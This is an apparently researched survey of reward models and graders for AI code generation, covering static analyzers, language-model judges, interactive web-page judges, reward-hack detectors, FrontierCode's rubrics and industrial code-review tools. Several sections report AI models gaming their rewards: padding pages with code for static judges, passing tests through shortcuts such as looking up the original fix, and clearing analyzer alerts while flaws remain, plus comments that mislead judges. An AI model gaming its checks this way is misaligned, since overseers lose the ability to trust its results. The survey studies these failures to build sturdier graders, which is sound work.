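Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, decided against using analyzers as a reward. They object that analyzers cover a limited set of weaknesses, run slowly, and often need complete code that compiles. However, speed depends on the set-up. Liu and colleagues analysed thousands of programs with CodeGuru in under a minute by putting many programs in one request.

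Wu and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to detect vulnerabilities and told it which CWE to look for in each program. It averaged 59% precision and 81% recall on four benchmarks. If about half the programs in those benchmarks are vulnerable, the model's false-alarm rate is about 56% and its separation is about 0.25, close to what CodeQL and Semgrep achieved on GPT-4o's programs.

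The training tasks had no tests, so to preserve functionality, the reward compares each program with the original model's answer and favours a similar length and syntax tree. A secure program that closely resembles the original answer scores about 8 points, an insecure one of the same length scores 2, and an empty one scores about −3. Leaving a flaw in place therefore scores higher than deleting the code. But a program can stop working even if its length and syntax tree stay similar, and this reward wouldn't detect that.

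On CWEval, whose tests were not used in the reward, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of secure programs from 34% to 39% but lowered the average share of functional tests its programs passed from 60% to 56%. The combined score, which gives insecure programs zero and secure ones their share of functional tests passed, rose from 32.9% to 34.3%. It rose by about 4 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and fell by about 1 point for CodeLlama. The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is relative and averages CWEval with a benchmark where another language model judges whether the programs work.

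### Alerts in the prompt

Alerts can also guide a model without changing its weights. Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways to do this on the three benchmarks and three models already described. In their Steering method, Semgrep checks the unfinished program after each new line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Their other method, Comment, inserts the alert into the code as a comment.

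They also tested FDSP, an existing method in which the model finishes a program and then repairs it until Bandit raises no alert, and a version of FDSP that uses Semgrep. As a control, they used Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own code without an analyzer.

The table gives the results on RiskyPy, the benchmark most favourable to analyzers. Each cell shows two changes in percentage points, the first in the share of programs that work and are clean, and the second in the share that work and are secure. The same language-model judge as before classifies programs as secure or not, so the second figure doesn't depend on the analyzers.

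| Method | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +47.0 / +11.9 | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 |
| Comment | +12.3 / −6.8 | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 |
| FDSP with Bandit | +43.8 / +13.7 | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +48.4 / +9.1 | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 |
| Self-Refine (no analyzer) | +16.4 / +11.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −9.1 |

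The four methods that use an analyzer give 12 comparisons. The share of working, clean programs rose significantly in all 12. The share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. It fell in seven, though none of those drops was statistically significant. With 73 tasks, the experiment could have missed small gains. The judge's errors would also make a real gain look smaller, but they are unlikely to have hidden gains of 20 to 30 points on both Qwen models.

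Much of the difference comes from false alarms. Before any guidance, 52.5% of DeepSeek's programs were working and secure, but only 10.0% were working and clean, meaning free of alerts. At least 42.5% were therefore working and secure but still triggered an alert. Clearing those alerts improves the clean score without changing security.

Self-Refine brought DeepSeek's share of working, secure programs to 63.5%, compared with 64.4% for Steering and 66.2% for the better version of FDSP, even though it left far more alerts in place. Most of DeepSeek's security gain was therefore available without an analyzer. However, Self-Refine used 18 times as many output tokens as unguided generation, while Steering used 1.7 times as many. Self-Refine also did not help the smaller Qwen model and seems to have hurt the larger one.

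Guidance from an analyzer did somewhat better in Le and colleagues' repair experiment, in which GPT-5.4-mini revised its CWEval programs over five rounds in response to CodeQL's findings. The share of programs that CodeQL classified as secure rose by 5.0 points, and the share that passed hidden tests of both function and security rose by 6.7 points. With feedback from FALCON's attacks instead, the share that passed the hidden tests rose by 25.2 points. CodeQL's alerts led to real improvements, but it reported too few of the flaws to produce large ones.

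### Which alerts led to repairs

Lunghi and colleagues also traced what happened after each Semgrep rule interrupted generation under Steering. They counted a flaw as fixed if the alert was gone and a working but insecure program had become secure and still worked. Only 11 of the 225 rules interrupted the models. The cells show how many programs Steering fixed and how many it broke, out of all the programs the rule had flagged.

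| What the rule objects to | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | 30 fixed, 2 broken (of 99) | 0 fixed, 2 broken (of 33) | 9 fixed, 6 broken (of 99) |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | 21 fixed, 0 broken (of 33) | 0 fixed, 6 broken (of 19) | 2 fixed, 23 broken (of 63) |
| `pickle`, which can run code hidden in a data file | 7 fixed, 2 broken (of 12) | 1 fixed, 4 broken (of 6) | 3 fixed, 6 broken (of 14) |
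| Commands that go through the system shell | 4 fixed, 5 broken (of 45) | 0 fixed, 5 broken (of 18) | 1 fixed, 3 broken (of 48) |

Only the XML rule fixed more programs than it broke on more than one model. The repair is a simple substitution, because the defusedxml library offers safer versions of the same functions. Removing `eval` from a calculator is harder, since the program then needs another way to evaluate expressions. DeepSeek usually managed that, while the Qwen models tended to delete the call and leave a broken program. The larger Qwen model had much the same trouble as the smaller one, despite having five times as many parameters. The counts for DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model combine three runs of the same tasks, so the number of independent cases is smaller than the totals.

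Across all rules and models, a rule interrupted a program in 780 cases. Steering fixed the flaw in 80 of them, and in 57 it cleared the alert from a working program that was still insecure. Those 57 include programs in which the model repaired the flagged line but a different flaw remained, so they are an upper limit on how often a model merely hid a problem from Semgrep. Lunghi and colleagues caution against reading them as deliberate concealment.

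### Alerts that contradict the task

Steering's prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. Semgrep's rule against listening on 0.0.0.0 does conflict with BaxBench's tasks, which require that setting. In 83 cases, the rule interrupted an application that worked without guidance, and the models removed the setting in 79 of them. Without it, an application typically accepts connections only from its own machine, so neither the users nor the benchmark's tests can reach it.

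An exploit can fail because the application no longer works. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that an exploit broke into fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 39% to 29%. With FDSP using Bandit, no exploit succeeded against any application, but only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications and none of the Qwen models' still worked.

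The paper's count of broken programs understates this damage because it labels a case "did nothing" if the original program was already secure, even if Steering then broke it. By that count, Steering broke 32 of DeepSeek's programs across all three benchmarks. But the fall from 66% to 48% on BaxBench alone means a net loss of about 45 working applications over the three runs.

The models didn't act on every alert. Another rule flags programs that fetch a web address supplied by the user, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that telling the model to ignore conflicting alerts isn't reliable enough and that developers should filter out such alerts before they reach the model.

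A training reward would need the same filter. Under REAL's formula with α at 0.5, a working application that listens on 0.0.0.0 and triggers the alert would earn 0.5. An application that accepts connections only from its own machine would fail every test but raise no alert, so it would also earn 0.5. The reward would not favor the setting that users need, and with a larger α it would favor removing that setting.

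## Experiments that mislead or optimize against language-model judges

An ordinary comment in `find_users` can change the verdict of a language-model judge, which reads the comment along with the code, but it has no effect on Bandit's alerts.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured this effect on judgments of correctness. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong human-written solution per problem. They deleted the existing comments, then made six kinds of change that don't affect a program's behaviour. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 then judged whether each program was correct, without tests or a reference solution.

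The table shows the results for GPT-4o on Python. The acceptance rates and separation follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 0.48 |
| Comment claims the code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| Comment claims an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% | 0.45 |
| Comment claims a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 0.51 |
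| Comments describe a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 0.43 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 0.43 |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 0.45 |

Comments about a different task had one of the largest effects. They changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points across all judges and languages, nearly always by making the judge stricter. Claims of inexperience also made judges stricter, changing accuracy by 5.6 points. Random variable names changed it by 4.3 points, usually by making judges more lenient, and a single unused function changed it by 3.1 points in no consistent direction. Claims of expertise had little effect: in the paper's main table, which covers four judges and four languages, they never changed accuracy by more than 4.5 points. Each figure is based on 200 programs, so changes of that size could be noise.

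The separation changes little because each cue shifts the verdicts on correct and wrong programs in the same direction. If every program included a claim that it was correct, GPT-4o would be more lenient but would distinguish right from wrong about as well as before. The claim does harm when only some programs include it, as could happen among several attempts at one training task. Adding it raises a wrong program's chance of acceptance from 37% to 49%. Fixing the program would raise that chance to 85%, so correctness still affects GPT-4o's verdicts much more than the claim does.

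Llama 3.1 70B was much easier to mislead. In JavaScript, it accepted 48.0% of wrong programs labeled as correct and 48.5% of correct programs with no such label. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Comments about a different task shifted GPT-4o's results by 20.8 points and those of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 16.1.

In further tests on Python with Gemini 2.0 Flash, larger amounts of unused code consistently made the judge more lenient. Adding eight unused functions, which made the programs more than five times as long, raised its acceptance of correct programs from 80% to 89% and of wrong ones from 37% to 53%. Longer random names also made it more lenient. The study tested only judgments of correctness, but people tend to find such names harder to follow, so a readability judge with the same tendency would reward worse code.

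Moon and colleagues tried to reduce the effects by prompting the judge to write test cases before scoring. The average shift on wrong programs fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, and on correct programs from 5.2 to 4.2. But the separation on unaltered programs also fell, from 0.43 to 0.34.

A simpler precaution would be to delete comments, standardize names and remove unused functions before the judge sees the code. That could work for judging correctness, but it wouldn't work for maintainability, because comments, names and dead code are part of what makes a program easy or hard to change.

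### Longer code for a judge that reads it

Moon and colleagues designed their changes by hand, but in the Qwen team's frontend experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, a model found a similar weakness through training. The model built web pages, and the team compared rewards from static judges with rewards from an interactive one.

The team's static judge uses source code, fixed screenshots and a checklist that averages 26 items per task. About 38% of the items concern function, and most of the rest concern content, appearance, layout and ease of use. A screenshot can't show whether a menu opens or a form rejects bad input, so the team instructs the judge to verify such behaviour from the code. Code that appears to implement a feature can therefore earn credit even if the feature doesn't work.

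When the team trained the model against static judges, it wrote more and more CSS, which controls a page's appearance, and JavaScript, which makes the page interactive, and this raised the judges' scores. Training against the interactive judge gave higher test scores, and code length stayed stable.

A richer page may need more code, so longer code isn't reward hacking in itself. But the model trained on the interactive judge did better without the extra length. This evidence would be stronger if people or an unrelated grader had produced the test scores. If the interactive judge produced them, the comparison favours the model trained on that judge.

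### Judging a page by operating it

The interactive judge works in four steps:

1. A program loads the page and records its controls, its state and the keyboard commands it responds to. The system also prepares a checklist from the user's request.
2. A language model plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in forms.
3. Playwright, a tool that controls web browsers, carries out the actions and records screenshots, changes to the page and error messages.
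4. The judge scores sampled frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

Suppose the checklist requires a sign-up form to reject malformed email addresses. A static judge may take a long validation function as evidence that the form does this. The interactive judge checks whether the form rejects a bad address in the browser, and merely making the code longer doesn't change that result. This only partly prevents the judge from rewarding length, because it also reads the source code and could give credit for length there.

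Planning every action in advance costs less than letting an agent decide each step, and it avoids errors that build up along the way. But a fixed plan leaves no way to investigate anything unexpected. A form that displays "saved" without saving anything would look correct unless the plan included reloading the page. When the team also gave the planner the checklist, the average ratings of the two models tested rose by about 15 points, so the rating depends partly on which actions the browser session includes.

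The team also used this judge to filter training data. The judge picked the best of four pages for each task, and the team fine-tuned an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus on those pages. The model's score on a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark from 1509 to 1545.

The human evaluation is better evidence than the automated benchmark, because the interactive judge apparently scores the benchmark too. In the team's reliability checks, repeated runs with the same model gave ratings up to 30 points apart, not much less than the 36-point gain. The experiment also lacks a control model trained on randomly chosen pages, so some of the six-point gain on the human evaluation may have come from the extra training alone.

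Neither the recording nor a person using the page can show whether the code is maintainable. Two pages can respond identically to every click even if one defines its main colour once and the other repeats it in 40 places. A judge that also reads the code could notice the repetition, but only if the checklist covers it, and just 7% of the items in the static judge's checklists were labelled technical. The recording also misses security flaws that the planned actions don't expose, such as the missing permission check on the user-search page. The Qwen team says current evaluators also have trouble measuring animation smoothness and overall visual polish.

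### Checklists for whole programs

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used a similar approach for programs that a model builds from a written specification. An evaluating agent turns the specification into a checklist, examines and runs the program, and gives it an overall score. The team checked those scores against the original test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four programs per task.

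Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. Others repaired the program before grading it, ran the program's own tests instead of writing new ones, or excused failed tests. With more precise instructions, the evaluator picked the best program on 67% of tasks, up from 58%. A still longer list of rules reduced this to 60%, so adding a rule for every known trick can make a judge worse.

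The next experiment included the control that the frontend study lacked. A stronger model wrote many programs and then graded them, and the team used the results to fine-tune Qwen 3.6 Turbo.

| Training data | Number of examples | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Selected by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All examples | 19,050 | 24.8 |

The score before training was 11.4. Without random selection as a comparison, the whole 12-point gain might have been credited to the evaluator, which accounts for only 1.9 points of it. Training on every example produced a still higher score but took more steps. The judge's share of the frontend gain may be different, but it can't be determined from the size of that gain alone.

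These results are more about whether code works than about its quality beyond tests. The team chose the evaluator's instructions because its scores tracked test-suite results, without considering how well it recognized maintainable code.

### A vulnerability judge as the reward

Wu and colleagues used a trained detector in place of an analyzer, as part of a system called SecCoderX. They built the detector from public collections of real vulnerabilities, where each example has a label and a CWE. GPT-4.1 first wrote explanations for about 37,000 labelled examples, covering what the code does, which weaknesses it might have and whether each is present. The team trained Qwen3-8B to imitate these explanations, then trained it with GRPO on another collection, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the label.

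The programming tasks came from the same kind of data. Given a piece of vulnerable code, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested applications in which it might occur and wrote tasks likely to lead a model into the same weakness. The resulting 24,000 tasks cover 24 CWEs and five languages, and each comes with the CWE that the judge checks for. Without that hint, the judge's average precision falls from 59% to 54% and its recall from 81% to 79%. With the hint, however, the reward can miss a different weakness in the same program.

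The judge's separation averages about 0.25 but varies widely between benchmarks. If half the programs in each benchmark are vulnerable, the separation is 0.44 on R2Vul, 0.23 on SVEN, 0.21 on ProSec and only 0.01 on PrimeVul. The judge's training data came partly from the R2Vul and PrimeVul collections, so training on data from a source didn't guarantee accuracy on it.

Each benchmark uses its own security checker, so the final security scores don't depend on this judge. All three trained models improved their security scores on both benchmarks. On CyberSecEval, the share of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's programs that passed the security check rose from 61.5% to 69.4%. Its smaller gain on CWEval, described earlier, came with a loss of functionality. The functionality scores on CyberSecEval are less independent because they come from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

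Averaged over the two benchmarks, 47.6% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's programs were secure. Training with the full reward raised this to 54.0%, but training without the judge's verdict raised it only to 48.1%. Nearly all the security gain therefore depended on the judge, even though it makes many mistakes. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' finding that a positive separation can be enough for learning.

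Removing the reward for keeping a similar syntax tree raised the share of secure programs by 2.0 points and the combined score by 0.5, but lowered functionality by 5.6.

These results show that the model learned something real about security, but it may also have learned to exploit the judge. One way to check would be to run the judge and the benchmark's checker on the same programs throughout training. If the judge's pass rate kept rising after the checker's levelled off, exploitation would be a likely explanation.

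### Hidden and changing rubrics

A model that can't see the rubric can still learn from its rewards which habits score well. Varying the wording of the judge's prompt may not help much either. In the Qwen team's comparison of eight models, a stricter prompt lowered the static judge's scores but didn't change the models' ranking. If both versions of a prompt favour long code, alternating between them will still reward it.

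Adding criteria in response to the model's behavior is more promising. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that the Qwen team used in its work on repairing software. The monitor looked for attempts that passed the tests by a shortcut, such as finding the original fix online. An agent reviewed recent attempts at regular intervals, focusing on those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list and penalized them in later training.

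Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests using a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, so a benchmark scored only by tests would have ranked the monitored model lower.

These figures also rely on the monitor to classify attempts as honest. An attempt that used a shortcut the reviewing agent missed would count as an honest success, so the true improvement could be smaller.

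### Several judges

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 transcripts of coding sessions, all written by a model and checked by software engineers. Reward hacking occurred in 268 of them.

GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when comparing several. The score is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest sessions, not the share of hacks caught. Because the sessions were split almost evenly between the two, random guessing would score about 50%. A detector that flagged only one in eight hacks and no honest sessions would score about 45%, so a low score can mean that a detector flags too few sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 fitted this pattern, with no false alarms but many missed hacks.

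Three of the models agreed with each other on 90.9% of transcripts (kappa 0.81), about as often as repeated runs of a single model did (90.1%, kappa 0.80). Using a different model therefore added little more variety than rerunning the same one. Since the models also made many mistakes, they must have shared most of them.

Some of those mistakes resemble the effects that Moon and colleagues found in older judges. The detectors often passed a hacked session because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, or because the coding agent had openly described its shortcut. They were also much worse at detecting style manipulation, such as excessive comments and needless length, than at detecting altered tests. Deshpande and colleagues tested models from around January 2026 on invented sessions, so the rates may not apply to newer judges or real training runs.

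Comparing attempts would fit easily into GRPO, which already generates several attempts for each task. But the models identified the type of hack best when 90% of the sessions in a group were honest and worst when only 25% were, so comparison may become less useful as a hack becomes more common during training.

Combining different kinds of evidence is likely to help more than combining several similar models. For example, Le and colleagues got better results by combining an analyzer's alerts with live attacks than by using either alone. A judge that watches a web page and another that reads its code would also be less likely to miss the same flaw.

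### An extra check on work that passes

The AI company Reflection describes another defence in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). When a patch passes its tests during training, a language-model judge examines the patch and the tests for signs of reward hacking. If it finds a successful hack, the patch earns no reward. The tests also run in a separate environment, so the model can't tamper with them by changing the environment it works in.

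This judge has to catch a larger share of shortcuts on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Suppose shortcuts always pass the tests, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of honest solutions. If honest attempts pass the tests half the time, their average reward is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so the judge must catch more than 52.5% of shortcuts to make them less rewarding. If honest attempts pass only 10% of the time, it must catch more than 90.5%.

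Reflection also removes tasks that might encourage cheating. For tasks in a computer terminal, it discards any that a strong model can't solve in a set number of attempts. It also has an adversarial agent try to pass each task with an inadequate solution, and discards the task if the agent succeeds. This leaves fewer shortcuts, although the model in training may find one the adversarial agent missed.

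For each software-repair task, the company asks a model three times whether the task meets each of several quality criteria, and a single valid objection rejects it. This strictness suits task selection because a false alarm removes only one task out of many. Applying the same rule to the model's solutions would more often withhold the reward from sound code.

### Periodic human review

People still need to verify that the automatic checks work. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, expert annotators compare the judges' verdicts on terminal tasks with what each check is meant to measure. Reflection revises the checks when the annotators disagree with them or when it discovers a new problem. For example, some tasks required the agent to work with a program without knowing its inner workings, but the agent could open the program and work out how it functioned.

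A fairly small review can reveal a common shortcut. If 2% of high-scoring attempts use it, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one example, and at 1% the chance is 63%. Reviewers still have to recognize the shortcut, and a sample drawn early in training may come before the model has learned it. Tracking code length throughout training takes almost no effort and would have shown that the Qwen team's web pages were getting longer, without any human review.

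Maintainability is harder to audit, because reviewers may disagree about whether a change is an improvement. Experimenters could at least show reviewers pairs of solutions, one from early in training and one from late, without saying which is which, and check whether they prefer the later code as much as the judge does. Both solutions in a pair should solve the same task and pass the same tests, so that the preference isn't due to one working better.

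## Graders at work in benchmarks and code review

FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that the company Cognition released in June 2026, uses tests, analyzers and language-model judges together to decide whether a patch is mergeable. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark scored by tests alone. A model also gets general guidelines for testing and style but must infer everything else from the code, as a human contributor would.

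### How FrontierCode grades a patch

The maintainers can choose from six kinds of check.

| Check | How it works | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | Runs the benchmark's tests on the patched program | Correct behaviour |
| Adaptive test | A language model adapts the tests to the patch's names and wording, then the system runs them | Correct behaviour when many solutions are valid |
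| Command | Runs the project's build, linter or other tools, which must report no error | Clean code that breaks nothing else |
| Reverse-classical test | Runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they must fail | Whether those tests detect the problem |
| Scope | Limits which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a language model's help | Restraint |
| Prompt | A language model scores the patch against a written criterion | Readability, design and conventions |

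Adaptive tests avoid rejecting a good patch just because it names a function differently, but the language model could also adapt a test to incorrect behaviour. The reverse-classical check exposes tests that would have passed without the patch. But when a task adds a new function, any test that calls it fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, regardless of what else the test checks.

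The maintainer marks each criterion as either a blocker or non-blocking. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets. A model's average score is therefore never higher than its pass rate, the share of its attempts that clear every blocker.

Under this rule, a single false alarm gives a sound patch a score of zero. If a task had ten blockers, and each independently failed 2% of sound patches by mistake, about 18% of sound patches would score zero.

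### The LOG_WARNING task

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints the prefix `warning:` to the standard error stream, and then use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
              << "Use it only for testing.\n";
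```

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, consistently sent only the first line through it:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so a test of the output can't distinguish them. But if the project later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version would put the first line in the file and leave the rest on the screen. Under the rubric, this maintainability fault is a blocker, so Claude's patch scores zero.

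The task was to use the function for every warning, which Claude's version arguably does. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a tidier version later, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had once accepted. FrontierCode measures whether a model can satisfy the maintainer who wrote the rubric.

### Testing the rubrics

Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tests the grading in an exercise Cognition calls a hack report. The author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for other ways to trick the grader. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid.

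The author then calibrates the rubric by writing four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. This could reveal badly chosen weights, like those that gave the injectable `find_users` a higher score than the safe version. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and the researchers also try to solve a random subset of the tasks. Since the same person writes the rubric and the four solutions, calibration shows that the scores match that person's ranking, but not that a second maintainer would agree with it.

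Lu and colleagues describe the benefit of this work in two ways. In their summary, they write that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, where a "false positive" is a miss. Later, they write that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and misclassifications also include false alarms. Both statements could be true only by coincidence. They base the figure on an analysis of agents' attempts but don't say who decided which verdicts were wrong.

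SWE-Bench Pro was also easy to beat. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, experienced engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and an agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks. Some tests required details that were missing from the prompt, while others let incomplete fixes pass. Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark, released a cleaned-up second version in September 2026, so comparisons with the first version are out of date.

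Lu and colleagues don't report how often FrontierCode's verdict on a model's patch matches a maintainer's own decision. Their evidence is the process itself and endorsements from four maintainers who took part. Outsiders would have trouble measuring this agreement because Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep models from training on them, though it lets model developers use the evaluation. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells Devin and, according to its research page, trains its own software-engineering models.

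### Version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) introduced harder tasks from 55% more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and it has 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. The earlier version in the table is 1.1, which gives a score of zero to attempts flagged for looking up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

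| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, came third on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, so the company has published a result unfavorable to itself. The drop could mean that SWE-2 had become better at the older kind of task than at programming generally, but Kimi K3 fell about as much.

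Extra blockers lower scores even if the models' code is no worse. In the earlier example, raising the number of blockers from 10 to 14 would increase the share of sound patches that score zero from 18% to 25%. The new tasks are also larger, and Cognition audited their criteria more rigorously, so the table can't show how much of the fall comes from false alarms.

In 80% of FrontierCode's new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Some of the differences correct errors, and one audit found a security vulnerability in a project's own code. FrontierCode's standard for "mergeable" therefore often differs from what the projects' maintainers accepted, and is probably stricter.

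### Meta's Code Quality Score

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Meta uses to comment on its engineers' code. The system uses two fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The first reads a code change and lists possible problems, such as duplicated logic. The second, a judge trained on developers' criticisms of earlier comments, scores each problem from 0 to 10. The system discards low-scoring problems and applies hand-written filters before showing the rest to an engineer.

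To test the system, the team had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro review 200 code changes. The team kept the problems that at least two engineers agreed on, which left about 80 changes.

| Configuration | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 13.5% | 9.3% |
| First model, judge and filters | 78.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles, with filters | 51.6% | 11.5% |

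The published rates imply a reference list of about 190 problems. In each run, the full system would have reported about three problems, two or three of them on the list, so its 78% precision is based on very few comments. A valid problem would also count as a mistake if none of the three commercial models had noticed it. The engineers could see which model had raised each problem.

The judge is less impressive on its own. On 200 comments, half of which developers had approved, its accuracy was 62% (a separation of 0.24), compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training. Most of the gain in precision therefore probably came from showing very few comments, and the hand-written filters were partly responsible for that.

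Meta made this trade because its developers cared more about valid comments than complete ones. More than 5,000 engineers have access to the system, and about 60% of the ratings they give its comments are positive. Engineers who ignore a comment without rating it don't affect that figure.

The same system would be almost useless as a training reward. If it flagged 1.2% of flawed programs and no sound ones, the average reward for sound code would be only 0.012 higher than for flawed code.

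### Which alerts developers act on

Whether developers respond to an alert depends partly on when they see it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the company first ran its analyzer Infer in batches and gave developers lists of alerts, they fixed almost none. When Infer commented on new changes during code review, they fixed over 70%, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same.

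*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as an alert after which the developer takes no positive action. This includes correct alerts that developers ignore because they don't understand them, but excludes alerts that lead to a useful tidy-up, even if the alert was mistaken. Google required new checks in its code-review system to keep the rate of effective false positives below 10%.

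ByteDance applies a similar idea to a language-model reviewer with more than 12,000 weekly users. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) measures how often developers later change the lines it flagged, and the company removes rules whose comments are accurate but rarely lead to a change. This makes the reviewer less annoying, but the company could also remove a correct rule about missing permission checks if developers habitually ignored it.

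### How often developers accept AI comments

Acceptance rates for AI reviewers vary from about 1% to 74% across studies, largely because the studies count different things. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) looked at comments that developers at one company accepted and implemented. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined about 53,000 comments on open-source Python projects. They called a comment useful if a person marked its discussion as resolved or reported fixing the problem.

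*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) applied a two-part test to 113,684 suggested code replacements, 88,011 of them from AI. A suggestion passed if the flagged line became more like the suggestion than the original and the change remained in the merged code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) used a language model to judge whether later changes addressed each comment from four AI tools.

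| Study | What counts as acceptance | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Developers accept and implement the comment | 73.8% | not compared |
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person resolves the discussion or reports a fix | 70.7% | not compared |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code resembles the suggestion | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | A later change addresses the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% | 60% |

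A Google system that checks code against the company's written best practices falls in between, with an estimated resolution rate near 40% (*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, 2026).

Both studies that compared AI and human reviewers found that developers accept human comments far more often. Some of that gap may reflect politeness, or human reviewers' ability to refuse to approve the change. The gap narrows when any related code change counts as acceptance. Zhong and colleagues found that such changes followed 24.5% of the discussions that AI reviewers started about human-written code, compared with 47.6% for human reviewers. Their data end in November 2025, so newer AI reviewers may do better.

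A rejected suggestion can still point to a real problem. Zhong and colleagues classified 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received replies. Of these, 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary, but in about 44% the developer fixed the problem differently, claimed to have fixed it, or planned to deal with it later.

Adopted AI suggestions increased the code's total cyclomatic complexity by an average of 0.04 points, while adopted human suggestions reduced it by 0.06. The researchers warn that the added complexity could make the code harder to maintain. However, the difference could come from the kind of suggestion rather than its quality, since 38% of the AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of the human ones, and fixing a defect often means adding a check.

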